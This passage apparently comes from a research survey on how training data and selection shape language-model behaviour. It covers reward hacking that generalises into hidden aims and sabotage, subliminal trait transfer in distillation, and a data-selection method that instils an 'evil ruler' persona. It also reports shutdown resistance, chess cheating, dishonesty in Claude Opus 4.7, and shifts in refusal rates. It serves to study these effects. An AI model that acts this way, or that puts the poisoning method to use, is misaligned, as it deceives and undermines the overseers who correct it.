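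In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), the language model proposes a task for a simulated robot, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments, and also writes the code for the world, the reward and the test of success. A second check discards tasks that are too similar to earlier ones. Starting from three tasks, the system invented ball games, deliveries and obstacle courses. In one run where the robot was actually trained, it learned 16 tasks and failed at six. The full system's tasks were significantly more varied than those produced without the model's judgement of interestingness or without its record of earlier tasks. But the model now influences the reward as well as the choice of task, and it can get the reward wrong. In one study, 50 people's verdicts on whether the robot had succeeded matched the automatic test only 73 per cent of the time.

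The gain in useful exploration is therefore well supported, at least in these simulated worlds. But the agent may hardly ever practise tasks that the model's training texts describe as dull or don't mention. If two tasks offer equal learning progress and the model labels one of them boring, OMNI picks that one about once in a thousand times. The agent then gets almost no practice at the boring task, even if it would later have helped the agent learn something useful.

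No one has measured this narrowing directly. Faldor and colleagues compared their system with weaker versions of itself, not with the range of tasks people would explore, and they can't rule out that some of its environments resemble ones in the model's training data. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) points out that exploring agents that use a language model to judge what is interesting don't check those judgements against what people actually select. Zhang and colleagues expect the model's judgements to become less reliable if someone trains a task generator to produce tasks the model rates as interesting, and they suggest updating the model with further human ratings.

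The practice tasks a model writes may be narrow partly because it lacks information about the environment, rather than because it prefers certain tasks. In *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration* (2025), a system explored phone and computer apps before writing practice tasks for them. Its tasks were more varied than those of a system that had not explored the apps, and the same agent could complete 46 per cent of them, compared with 21 per cent of the other system's tasks.

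*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes a similar judge for psychology. A critic model would assess the result of each automated experiment and suggest what to try next, while people would still define the problem and the standards for evaluating theories. A critic that rewards interesting discoveries labels outcomes, so it would have a more direct influence than the judge in OMNI.

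### Environments that reward cheating

In CoinRun and the maze games, the reward was correct but the levels were misleading. A training environment can also reward something its designer didn't intend. For example, a program learning to write code usually earns its reward by passing automatic tests, but it may find a way to pass them without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking.

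MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied what else a language model learns when it learns to cheat in training. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, either in extra training documents or in its instructions, then trained it in real coding environments from the AI company Anthropic that they knew were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways that no one had rewarded. When the researchers asked it simple questions, such as what its goals were, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear well behaved while hiding other aims. When they gave it a coding task from AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

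Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. It misbehaved less when researchers prevented the cheating, made the safety training more varied, or told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The last measure reduced the misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the model still cheated. The proposed explanation is that a model with permission to cheat does not learn to associate cheating with bad behaviour in general.

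The training rewarded the cheating itself, so this is not a case of selection alone. The reward explicitly, and wrongly, labelled cheating as a good way to write code. But nobody rewarded sabotage or hidden aims. Those came from how the model generalised, much as models can after fine-tuning on narrow sets of bad examples.

Some forms of permission to reward hack seem to prevent wider misbehaviour better than others. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a model first trained on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. It then practised on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, while a control model used a version of the environment with the loopholes closed. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) finds that the design of the environment determines whether earlier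 safety training makes harmful behaviour more or less likely.

The choice of training data can still determine whether a model starts to cheat. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) built an environment that records separately whether a model's answer passes the tests and whether it is mathematically correct. They found that models could learn to cheat from fine-tuning data even when only 1 per cent of the examples contained cheating. The cheating resurfaced during reinforcement learning, which made it more common and spread it to other kinds of task.

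## Can selecting ordinary data change a language model's values?

The models that learned to cheat on coding tests also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. Something similar can happen without any rewards, when developers fine-tune a model on written examples. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025, and *Nature* published a version of their report in 2026. They fine-tuned a well-behaved language model on programming requests and answers in which the code had security holes, then asked it ordinary questions unrelated to programming. In their MIT lecture notes, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) explain that the model had become more likely to give broadly harmful answers to these questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

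One explanation is that the model infers what sort of character would write such text. In pretraining, it learns to continue texts by all kinds of writers, and later training makes it answer as a helpful assistant. A helpful assistant would rarely hand over insecure code without a warning, so training on such code makes the model answer more like a malicious character.

In Bayesian terms, suppose the model considers three characters. An honest assistant has a prior probability of 0.989 and writes insecure code one time in a hundred. A malicious character has a prior of 0.01, and a character that is malicious only when writing code has a prior of 0.001. Both always write insecure code. After three insecure examples, the honest assistant has almost no probability left, while the malicious character has 91 per cent and the narrower one 9 per cent. The ratio between the last two is still ten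 to one because both were equally likely to produce the examples. This account also fits the finding that models misbehaved less when researchers told them cheating was acceptable, because a well-behaved character might cheat with permission.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) list two other explanations in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*: ordinary learning from the data and the geometry of the model's internal workings. They point out that each explanation implies a way to predict which datasets will have side effects, but that researchers had too few cases to test the predictions.

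Even harmless examples can change a model's behavior. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on outdated names for birds, and it began to behave as if it lived in the nineteenth century. A reader of that dataset would notice that the names were old, but a harder case is a dataset of everyday questions and answers in which nothing would look unusual.

### Scoring ordinary examples for a hidden trait

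*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the MIT lecture, shows how to select such a dataset. Its method, logit-linear selection, picks a subset of existing preference pairs to make a model behave as if it had received a particular instruction. The instruction might be to love owls, even though none of the selected pairs mentions an owl.

Developers often place an instruction of this kind, called a system prompt, ahead of a conversation. Let s be the system prompt, p a user's question, r⁺ the preferred answer and r⁻ the rejected one. A language model that acts as the selector calculates how probable each answer is with the system prompt and without it. The score of the pair is

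score = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

Suppose a pair has two answers about how to store bread. Without the system prompt, their log-probabilities are −40 and −42, so the preferred answer leads by 2. With the system prompt, which tells the model to love owls, they are −41 and −43.3, so the lead is 2.3. The score is the increase in the lead, 0.3, even though both answers became less likely. A person who read the answers would probably see no reason for the increase.

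Shetty's *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (2026) reports that the team used OLMo 2, a selector with seven billion parameters, to score Tulu 2.5, a standard collection of preference pairs for training helpful assistants. They kept the top tenth and removed any pairs directly related to the trait. Slides from a Stanford session on the paper, *Subliminal Effects* (2026), add that the method adjusts each score for the length of the answers and discards pairs with negative scores.

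The team then fine-tuned a model on the remaining pairs without the system prompt, using a method called direct preference optimisation. For each pair, its loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [change in log P(r⁺ | p) − change in log P(r⁻ | p)])

where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) and the changes are measured from the model before fine-tuning. The loss starts at 0.69 and falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one. The number β controls how far the model moves. To bring the loss down to 0.13, the preferred answer has to gain 20 units of log-probability if β is 0.1, but only 2 if β is 1.

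### Why weak signals add up

The method depends on an assumption about how language models respond to system prompts. Imagine a huge table with a row for every possible system prompt and a column for every possible question and answer. Each cell holds the log-probability of that answer to that question under that system prompt. Aden-Ali and colleagues assume that the table is approximately low-rank, which means that a fairly short list of numbers can describe each row and each column:

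log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

Here φ(s) is the list for the system prompt and ψ(p, r) is the list for the question and answer. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Lists of only about 10,000 numbers capture most of the table's structure, even though the table has a row for every possible text.

The evidence for this comes from an earlier study by Golowich, Liu and Shetty, who examined parts of such tables for a range of modern models. The approximation improved steadily as they allowed longer lists. The pattern was absent in untrained models and appeared during pretraining. They also produced a coherent answer to one question by combining a model's outputs for unrelated or nonsensical questions, which would be impossible if the table's rows had nothing to do with each other.

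If the assumption holds, a system prompt moves the model in the direction v = φ(s) − φ(no prompt). Each preference pair also has a direction, the difference between the lists for its two answers. The score measures how closely the pair's direction aligns with v.

Suppose each direction were a list of just two numbers, and the owl instruction had the direction (1, 0.5). One pair has the direction (3, −5.8) and therefore a score of 3 − 2.9 = 0.1. Another has (−2, 4.4) and a score of −2 + 2.2 = 0.2. Both directions are almost entirely unrelated to owls. Added together, they give (1, −1.4), with a score of 0.3. The unrelated parts largely cancel out, while the small parts that agree with the owl direction add up.

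The same thing happens with thousands of pairs. Suppose each selected pair pushes the model towards the trait by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The total push grows in proportion to the number of pairs, while its random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

| Number of pairs | Expected total push | Random variation in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
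| 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 25,000 | 250 | 158 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

With 100 pairs, the total points towards the trait only about 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, but with 25,000 the figure rises to about 94 per cent. An auditor who reads a sample can therefore miss what a model would learn from the whole set.

The selector's scores don't have to be accurate for this to work. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. An average push of 0.01 then requires a correlation of only about 0.006 between a pair's score and its real effect on the model.

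Shetty also gives a theorem for the case where the selector is similar to the model before fine-tuning. If the low-rank assumption and some milder conditions hold, fine-tuning on the selected pairs changes the model's preferences between answers in a way that correlates with the changes the system prompt would have caused. The theorem gives the direction of the change but not how often the trait will appear in answers to a particular question. The Stanford slides still list as an open question whether low rank is the real explanation.

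### Animals, Spanish and an evil ruler

Aden-Ali and colleagues tried three kinds of system prompt.

| What the system prompt told the selector | What the researchers removed from the data | What they counted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| To love a certain animal and bring it up in everything | Every pair that mentioned the animal | Answers that mentioned the animal |
| To reply only in a certain language, such as Spanish | Everything that wasn't in English | Answers in that language |
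| To act as an evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity | Pairs directly related to the instruction | Answers that a judge model considered misaligned |

For the animals and languages, they asked ten general-knowledge questions a hundred times each. The fine-tuned models showed all three kinds of trait without being given the system prompt. When asked for advice on personal budgeting, one model compared money to a garden and warned of "the elephant in the bushes", meaning a large unexpected bill. Another, asked how it would handle challenges to its authority as ruler of a kingdom, recommended punishing dissent harshly and rewriting the public record in its own favour.

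The language result is the most surprising of the three. A pair about gardening might favour a playful answer that would also suit an animal lover, but it is harder to see what in an all-English dataset could favour Spanish.

The traits also appeared in models from other families, which weren't used to choose the data. Syla and Li explain this by assuming that different models represent questions and answers in roughly the same way, so a question-answer pair's direction is similar in all of them. By contrast, Anthropic found that training on number sequences written by a model with a trait doesn't reliably pass the trait on to a model with a different starting point.

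Other researchers have since reproduced the effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment that selected preference pairs this way, using system prompts for extreme flattery and for an evil AI. After fine-tuning, the models showed more of the chosen trait than before, and more than models trained on a random subset. In another replication, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, the effect grew with the rank of the adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers can train in place of the whole model. A higher rank lets the adapter change the model's behavior in more ways.

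### Did the labels or the selector do the work?

Preference pairs are more than bare examples, because each has a label marking one answer as better. Swapping the two answers would turn a score of 0.3 into −0.3. But the labels rank the answers as replies from a helpful assistant, not for love of owls or a wish to rule humanity. The selector leaves every label unchanged and only chooses which pairs to show, like the honest teacher who picks a far-out point on the true line.

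The method also works without rankings, though less well. For a plain question and answer, the score is log P(r | p, s) − log P(r | p). Aden-Ali and colleagues expect this version to be weaker because the answers in such datasets are less varied, so their directions tend to be similar and leave less to choose from. Ye and colleagues tried it for eight behaviours, and four of the eight selected datasets passed their checks for raising the behaviour above its usual rate.

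The other objection, that the information about owls comes from the selector and not from the ordinary data, is correct. The system prompt affects the data only through the selector's scores, and a random subset of the same pairs doesn't have the same effect. The choice of pairs can carry this information. If a selector keeps a tenth of 250,000 pairs, for example, there are enough possible selections that one could in principle encode about 117,000 bits, or 15 kilobytes, far more than a one-sentence instruction needs.

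The experiments show that someone who wants a despotic model can get closer to one by choosing among harmless-looking examples, even if ordinary preference data aren't full of hidden despotism. Syla and Li suggest that the selected data amplify tendencies already latent in the model. OLMo 2 could score the pairs because it could already act as an evil ruler when told to. A trait outside a model's hypothesis space would be much harder to teach this way.

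The experiments do not show whether data selection changes a model's behaviour when nobody is trying to instil a trait. Developers routinely filter training data, usually to save computing time or improve accuracy.

### Filters chosen for efficiency

Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, tested four common ways of choosing fine-tuning data from a pool of about 300,000 instructions with answers, covering conversation, mathematics, code and safety. A random selector was the baseline. A loss-based selector chose examples that the current model predicted poorly, a quality-based one chose answers rated highly for things like clarity and completeness, and a diversity-based one chose examples from many subjects. Each could use a tenth of the pool, measured in tokens. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters three times on each selection, without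 preference pairs or rewards.

| Selector | Task score | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Average length in tokens | Sycophancy errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 184 | 24.7 |
| Loss | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 202 | 28.5 |
| Quality | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 207 | 26.8 |
| Diversity | 69.4 | 82.3% | 10.4% | 189 | 25.4 |
| Corrected | 71.4 | 81.9% | 10.5% | 190 | 25.2 |

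The loss-based and quality-based selectors produced models with task scores only 0.8 points apart, but the loss-based model refused 76.9 per cent of harmful requests and the quality-based model refused 85.1 per cent. The quality-based model also refused more harmless requests, while the loss-based model more often agreed with a user's false premise or leading opinion, an error known as sycophancy.

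Two selections of training data can improve a model's accuracy equally but move its refusals in opposite directions. Suppose one parameter affects only accuracy and another affects only refusals. A gradient step might change them by 1 and 0.5 on average with the first selection, and by 1 and −0.5 with the second. In a real model, no single parameter controls refusals, but training can still move the parameters in a direction that changes refusals without affecting accuracy, and an accuracy test can't detect that change.

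The selected examples explain many of the differences, but not all. Long answers were 1.68 times as common in the quality-based selection as in the pool, and answers with signs of refusal were 1.47 times as common. In the loss-based selection, answers that agreed with the user's premise were 1.31 times as common as in the pool. Refusals were also 1.25 times as common, yet the model trained on that selection refused fewer harmful requests than the random baseline. The refusal counts don't show which requests were refused.

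Zeng and colleagues conclude that choosing data for quality can mean choosing a persona. A teacher who defines quality as clarity and completeness may not mean to favour caution, but the highly rated answers in this pool were more often long and more often refusals.

Their correction adds a penalty to the selector's objective:

value of a selection = usefulness of its examples + bonus for coverage − ρ × (difference between its mix and the pool's mix)²

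The mix records features such as answer length, refusals and agreement with the user, and ρ sets their weight. If 30 per cent of the answers in the pool were long, long answers would make up about 50 per cent of the quality-based selection and about 34 per cent of the corrected one. The corrected selector kept nearly all the gain in task score and brought most of the other measures close to the baseline. Balancing the topics alone did little to correct the share of long answers, because an answer on any topic can be long.

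Selecting more of the pool also reduced the differences, but some remained when the selectors used a quarter of it. The shifts in behaviour are moderate, and the results come from one model. Zeng and colleagues combine the shifts into a single drift score, which is hard to interpret. They define it in units of the variation between repeated random runs, but all its values are below 1, which would normally mean the shifts were smaller than that variation. The correction assumes that the original pool has the right mix. If the pool contains too many flattering answers, a selector that matches the pool will choose too many as well.

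### Thousands of datasets with side effects

Before Ye and colleagues' study, researchers knew of only dozens of datasets with surprising side effects, which they had built by hand or found by accident. Ye and colleagues automated the search with a program that proposed datasets of about 150 questions and answers, fine-tuned a small model on them, and checked whether a chosen behaviour became more common. The data also had to read like ordinary training material, and the side effect had to be hard to predict from it.

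The search covered eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed and speaking as if it were the nineteenth century. It produced 9,119 candidates, and a stronger model judged that 6,575 of them still had the intended side effect. One dataset consisted of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised.

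Ye and colleagues then fine-tuned five other models on every dataset, and 72 per cent of the datasets produced the side effect in all five. The share was 85 per cent for the nineteenth-century persona and 55 per cent for advice that encouraged drunk driving. It was also lower for the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict. This suggests that the side effects depend largely on the data, not just on one model's quirks.

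The program wrote or rewrote the examples in most of these datasets, so they are not evidence about selection in the strict sense. Only the four from logit-linear selection consist entirely of examples picked from an existing collection. The others still show that many harmless-looking datasets can change a model's behaviour, so a teacher could choose one without knowing its effect on the model.

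Ye and colleagues also asked 25 machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and guess which of the eight behaviours each would cause. Four failed an attention check. The remaining 21 made 168 guesses about 64 datasets, taking a median of 2.6 minutes over each. They were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the best language model.

Many datasets caused several behaviours and any of them counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 50 per cent rather than one in eight. This inflates the scores. About 67 per cent of the datasets made models more likely to resist shutdown, so always giving that answer would have beaten the researchers, and the language model gave it often. If only the behaviour the search had aimed for counts as correct, the researchers scored 21 per cent and the model 57 per cent, with chance at 12.5 per cent. The model clearly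 did better than the researchers under either rule, but it still missed many of the intended effects.

The side effects were often modest. A dataset could qualify by raising a behaviour clearly above its usual rate, even if the behaviour remained uncommon. Some datasets did not produce their effect when Ye and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning. The tests covered only single replies. Commercial training sets are also much larger than 150 examples, so a small dataset's effect might fade or change when developers mix the dataset with other material.

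### Business skills and dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7

At least one case comes from a widely used commercial model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on pre-release tests, describes training given to the previous version, Claude Opus 4.7, that focused on business skills and on holding its own against adversarial agents. Anthropic later discovered that this had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left that training out for Opus 4.8.

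The two models' results in Vending-Bench 2 show a possible downside of removing it. In this simulation, a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email and set prices.

| Effort setting | Opus 4.7's final balance | Opus 4.8's final balance |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Opus 4.8 didn't show the misaligned behaviour that Opus 4.7 had shown in the simulation, but it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals. Anthropic says it is working on training to improve these business skills without making the model less ethical.

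Anthropic could examine its own training, which makes its account more credible, but the system card doesn't report how much of the dishonesty this training caused. The two models also differed in other ways, so the whole gap in their balances can't be attributed to this training. The training may also have rewarded profitable behaviour, so the examples alone may not have caused the dishonesty. Still, the case shows that a developer can choose a sensible subject for training and unintentionally change a model's honesty.

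### Forecasting side effects before training

Developers usually discover such effects only after training, and sometimes after release. In 2026, several groups began trying to predict them from the data. The simplest approach is to show a sample to an existing language model and ask what training on it would do. Ye and colleagues had three models choose the answer from a list of eight behaviours. All three missed the intended behaviour for 20 per cent of the datasets. Another model, which could name any four side effects, missed the intended one for 19 per cent. Some of these misses weren't really errors, because the model had named a different behaviour that the data also caused. Larger models weren't always better at the task.

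A second approach is to train a model to make these predictions, as Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues did in *Alignment forecasting* (2026). A third uses interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In *Anatomy of post-training* (2026), Leon Bergen and colleagues use interpretability methods to characterise training data and shape what a model learns from that data.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes SALVE, a method that searches for a written prompt expressing what a dataset teaches. The researchers applied it to preference pairs that a selector had chosen for flattery or malice, and it recovered prompts that reflected the hidden trait, even when the selector and the fine-tuned model were different. As a control, they applied it to random preference pairs.

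Developers could also use the logit-linear score to screen a dataset before training on it. They could write a system prompt for each trait they want to avoid, such as dishonesty, and calculate the dataset's average score for each prompt. An unusually high average would be a reason to look more closely. But developers have to think of the trait first, and few would check whether a course in business skills could teach a model dishonesty, or whether a list of birds could give it a nineteenth-century outlook.

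## Do a teacher model's traits pass through the data it writes?

A selector such as OLMo 2 only picks among existing answers. Developers also use distillation, in which one language model (the teacher) writes the data that trains another (usually called the student). A company might distil a large model into a smaller one that costs less to run. It can filter the teacher's output first, hoping the student will pick up the teacher's skills but not its faults.

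### A love of owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed that such filtering can fail. They used a system prompt to give a teacher model a preference for owls and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They threw out every reply that wasn't purely numbers in a strict format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt, and asked it about its favourite animal.

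*Nature* published the study in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students of a GPT-4.1 teacher named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for students of a teacher with no favourite. Both groups trained on lists of numbers, so the format alone can't explain the difference.

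Traits also passed through code and through step-by-step reasoning about mathematics problems. In one version with a misaligned teacher, the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and kept only reasoning that was correct and looked well behaved. The students still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* quotes a student that was asked what it would do as ruler of the world and replied that "the best way to end suffering is by eliminating humanity".

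Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filters had missed some reference to the trait. They read many examples themselves, asked language models to classify the data, and placed examples in a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait. The researchers also tried students based on different models. Lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student based on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. If the lists had contained a readable hint about owls, both students should have been able to use it. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because both began as the same partly trained model.

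Ordinary prose can carry a preference in the same way. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), training on a biased teacher's faithful paraphrases raised students' preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to the preference, and by 18.1 points when the texts contradicted it.

### Why imitation pulls the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain these results. Suppose a teacher and student start with the same parameters, and the teacher then changes slightly. If the student takes one small enough gradient step towards matching the teacher's outputs, it moves towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are.

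The core of the argument has three steps. Let Δ be the small change in the teacher's parameters, and let J list how strongly one output responds to each parameter.

1. The teacher's output now differs from the student's by about J·Δ.
2. To reduce half the squared difference, the student changes its parameters by η × (J·Δ) × J, where η is the step size.
3. The dot product of this change with Δ is η × (J·Δ)², which can't be negative.

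The student therefore never moves away from the teacher. It moves closer unless J·Δ is zero, in which case the teacher's change did not affect that output.

A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows how copying a teacher's output can change an unrelated trait in the student. The model's fondness for owls is a + b, and the number it writes is 2a − b. Teacher and student both start with a and b at 0. Training the teacher to be fonder of owls moves it to a = 0.1 and b = 0.1, so it now writes 0.1. A student trained to copy this number with a step size of 0.2 moves to a = 0.04 and b = −0.02. Its fondness for owls rises to 0.02, although it was trained only on the number.

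If the model wrote a − 2b instead, owl training would lower the teacher's number to −0.1, and copying that number would again raise the student's fondness to 0.02. Whether owl training raises or lowers the number, a student built the same way has to match it by shifting its parameters in a direction that also raises its fondness for owls.

The argument fails if the student's outputs depend on its parameters differently from the teacher's. Suppose the teacher writes 2a − b but the student writes a − 2b. Copying the teacher's 0.1 moves the student to a = 0.02 and b = −0.04, and its fondness for owls falls to −0.02. In a neural network, the starting parameters help determine how each output responds to later changes in the parameters, which is why the theorem requires the teacher and student to start with the same ones.

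Real training takes many steps, which the theorem doesn't cover. Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied multi-step training in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, using a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned the digits. The student started with the same parameters as the teacher, but learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

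The student then recognised 55 per cent of real digits, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. About 78 per cent of its training steps pointed towards better digit recognition, but only very slightly. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of the steps that pointed that way, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, although the student matched the three outputs as well as before. So a small but consistent bias in the training steps can have a large effect. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, extend the mathematics to many steps and find that the shared start is necessary in this kind of experiment.

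However, a shared start doesn't guarantee a large effect. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, then let students copy only the teachers' outputs for handwritten digits. Students with a small, simple network confused the clothes about 41 per cent as often as their teachers. Students with convolutional networks, which are designed for images, hardly ever did. In a separate experiment, transfer weakened once the teacher had moved far from the shared start, where the theorem's approximation no longer holds.

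### Is the effect an artefact of how students train?

Developers often train an adapter instead of the whole model to save computing power. In the usual method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, each table of parameters W becomes

W + (α ÷ r) × BA

where B and A are two thin tables, r is the adapter's rank and α sets the size of the change. A table of 4,000 by 4,000 has 16 million entries, but an adapter of rank 1 has only 8,000.

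Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained Qwen2.5 student models on 10,000 lists of numbers. The teacher's preferences passed to the students best at middling LoRA ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for owls, and weakly or not at all at very low and very high ranks. They did not pass through full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the original parameters.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. At rank 32, one student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent without a system prompt, close to the 8.9 per cent of an untrained model. Nief and colleagues concluded that passing on behaviour this way is unstable.

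*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, November 2026) corrected part of this account. Lower-rank adapters need larger gradient steps, and when the step size was tuned separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning could also pass on the preference, but it needed far more data.

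Feng and colleagues attribute the pattern to regularisation, which means methods that stop a learner from fitting its examples too closely. The penalty λ in ridge regression is one such method, and a low rank has a similar effect. When they added a penalty to a rank-256 adapter, it acquired the preference about as strongly as an ordinary rank-8 adapter, or more so. They suggest that a love of cats is a simple change that accounts for all the lists at once, while a less constrained student can learn the patterns in the numbers without it.

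Training on more distinct lists also helped the trait pass to the learner, but repeating a small set didn't have the same effect. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) explains that each list gives only a noisy clue to the teacher's trait, and that new lists average out the noise while repeating the same lists does not.

In both studies, full fine-tuning on tens of thousands of lists had little effect. The newer study shows that transfer can occur without LoRA, but it reports each student's result at the step size that gave the strongest transfer. A developer who chose settings for other reasons might see much less transfer.

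### Teachers and students with different starting points

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether a teacher and student must share a starting point for a trait to pass between them. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models that come in versions with different starting parameters or training data. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated under many settings, and compared these students with controls trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers.

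| What teacher and student shared | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting parameters, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither starting parameters nor data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Students seldom beat every control by chance, so even the last rows show real transfer. The transfer was usually small, though a few students gained far more than the median. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability. Tang and colleagues also passed on a preference through full fine-tuning with plain gradient steps.

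These results don't contradict the theorem, which shows that a shared start is sufficient to pull a student towards its teacher, not that it is necessary. Cloud and colleagues found no reliable transfer between unrelated models, but a difference of a point or two is easy to miss. A shared start seems to make the effect large, but a weaker effect can occur without one.

That weaker signal may partly lie in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists in which each number appeared as often as in the teacher's lists, but with no other pattern. These lists kept 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer between identical models in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. The order of the numbers, or their relation to the question, must therefore matter more in OLMo.

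In another version, the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied its own probabilities for each next word. Preferences passed between different models about as readily as between copies of the same model. But the teacher's probabilities covered animal names even when no animal appeared in the text. Removing these names from the comparison greatly reduced the effect, and nearly eliminated it when a small Pythia model taught a larger one.

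### What carries the trait?

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace the effect to a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. They found that a system prompt about cats acts much like such a vector in the teacher, and that the student learns a similar one. Removing the vector while the teacher wrote its number lists prevented nearly all the transfer. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs couldn't make Qwen name those animals, and students didn't acquire those preferences from the lists either.

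The connection between the vector and the numbers may be an accident of the model's parameters. A cat-loving model might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives, but it might also favour 574 for no reason anyone could state. To separate these possibilities, Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to a model's parameters and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Noise should have weakened the transfer if meaningful associations carried the preference, but transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. The result doesn't rule out a role for meaning, but it strongly suggests that accidental connections matter.

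Hadley and Gultepe found that students imitate a steering vector when the teacher's bias came from one, but not when it came from a system prompt. Their result for system prompts conflicts with that of Blank and colleagues. The studies used different models and calculated their vectors differently, which may account for some of the disagreement.

Related traits can pass to a student together, even through accidental connections. In Zhao and Zhong's *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher that loved emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. The study tested sets of 30 traits, such as colours, animals and cities. In 678 of 900 cases (75 per cent), some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. This would happen about 97 per cent of the time if the gains were unrelated to the teacher's trait, so the lower figure suggests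 that the trait does influence the student, but imprecisely. Developers who test a student only for the teacher's exact trait could miss a closely related one.

### Skills, conditional rules and cheating

The *Nature* study dealt mainly with simple traits, which it lists as a limitation. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested more complicated ones, always with a teacher and student from the same model.

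| What the teacher had learned or was steered to do | Student before training | Student afterwards | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count letters in a list of words | 27.3% correct | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Try to cheat in a chess game it can't win fairly | 10.9% of games | 58.3% | 100% |

The letter-counting student trained on answers to unrelated instructions, and the chess student trained on numbers. Another teacher had learned to answer in French if a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, also trained on numbers, answered in French to 23.5 per cent of prompts with a woman's name and to none with a man's name.

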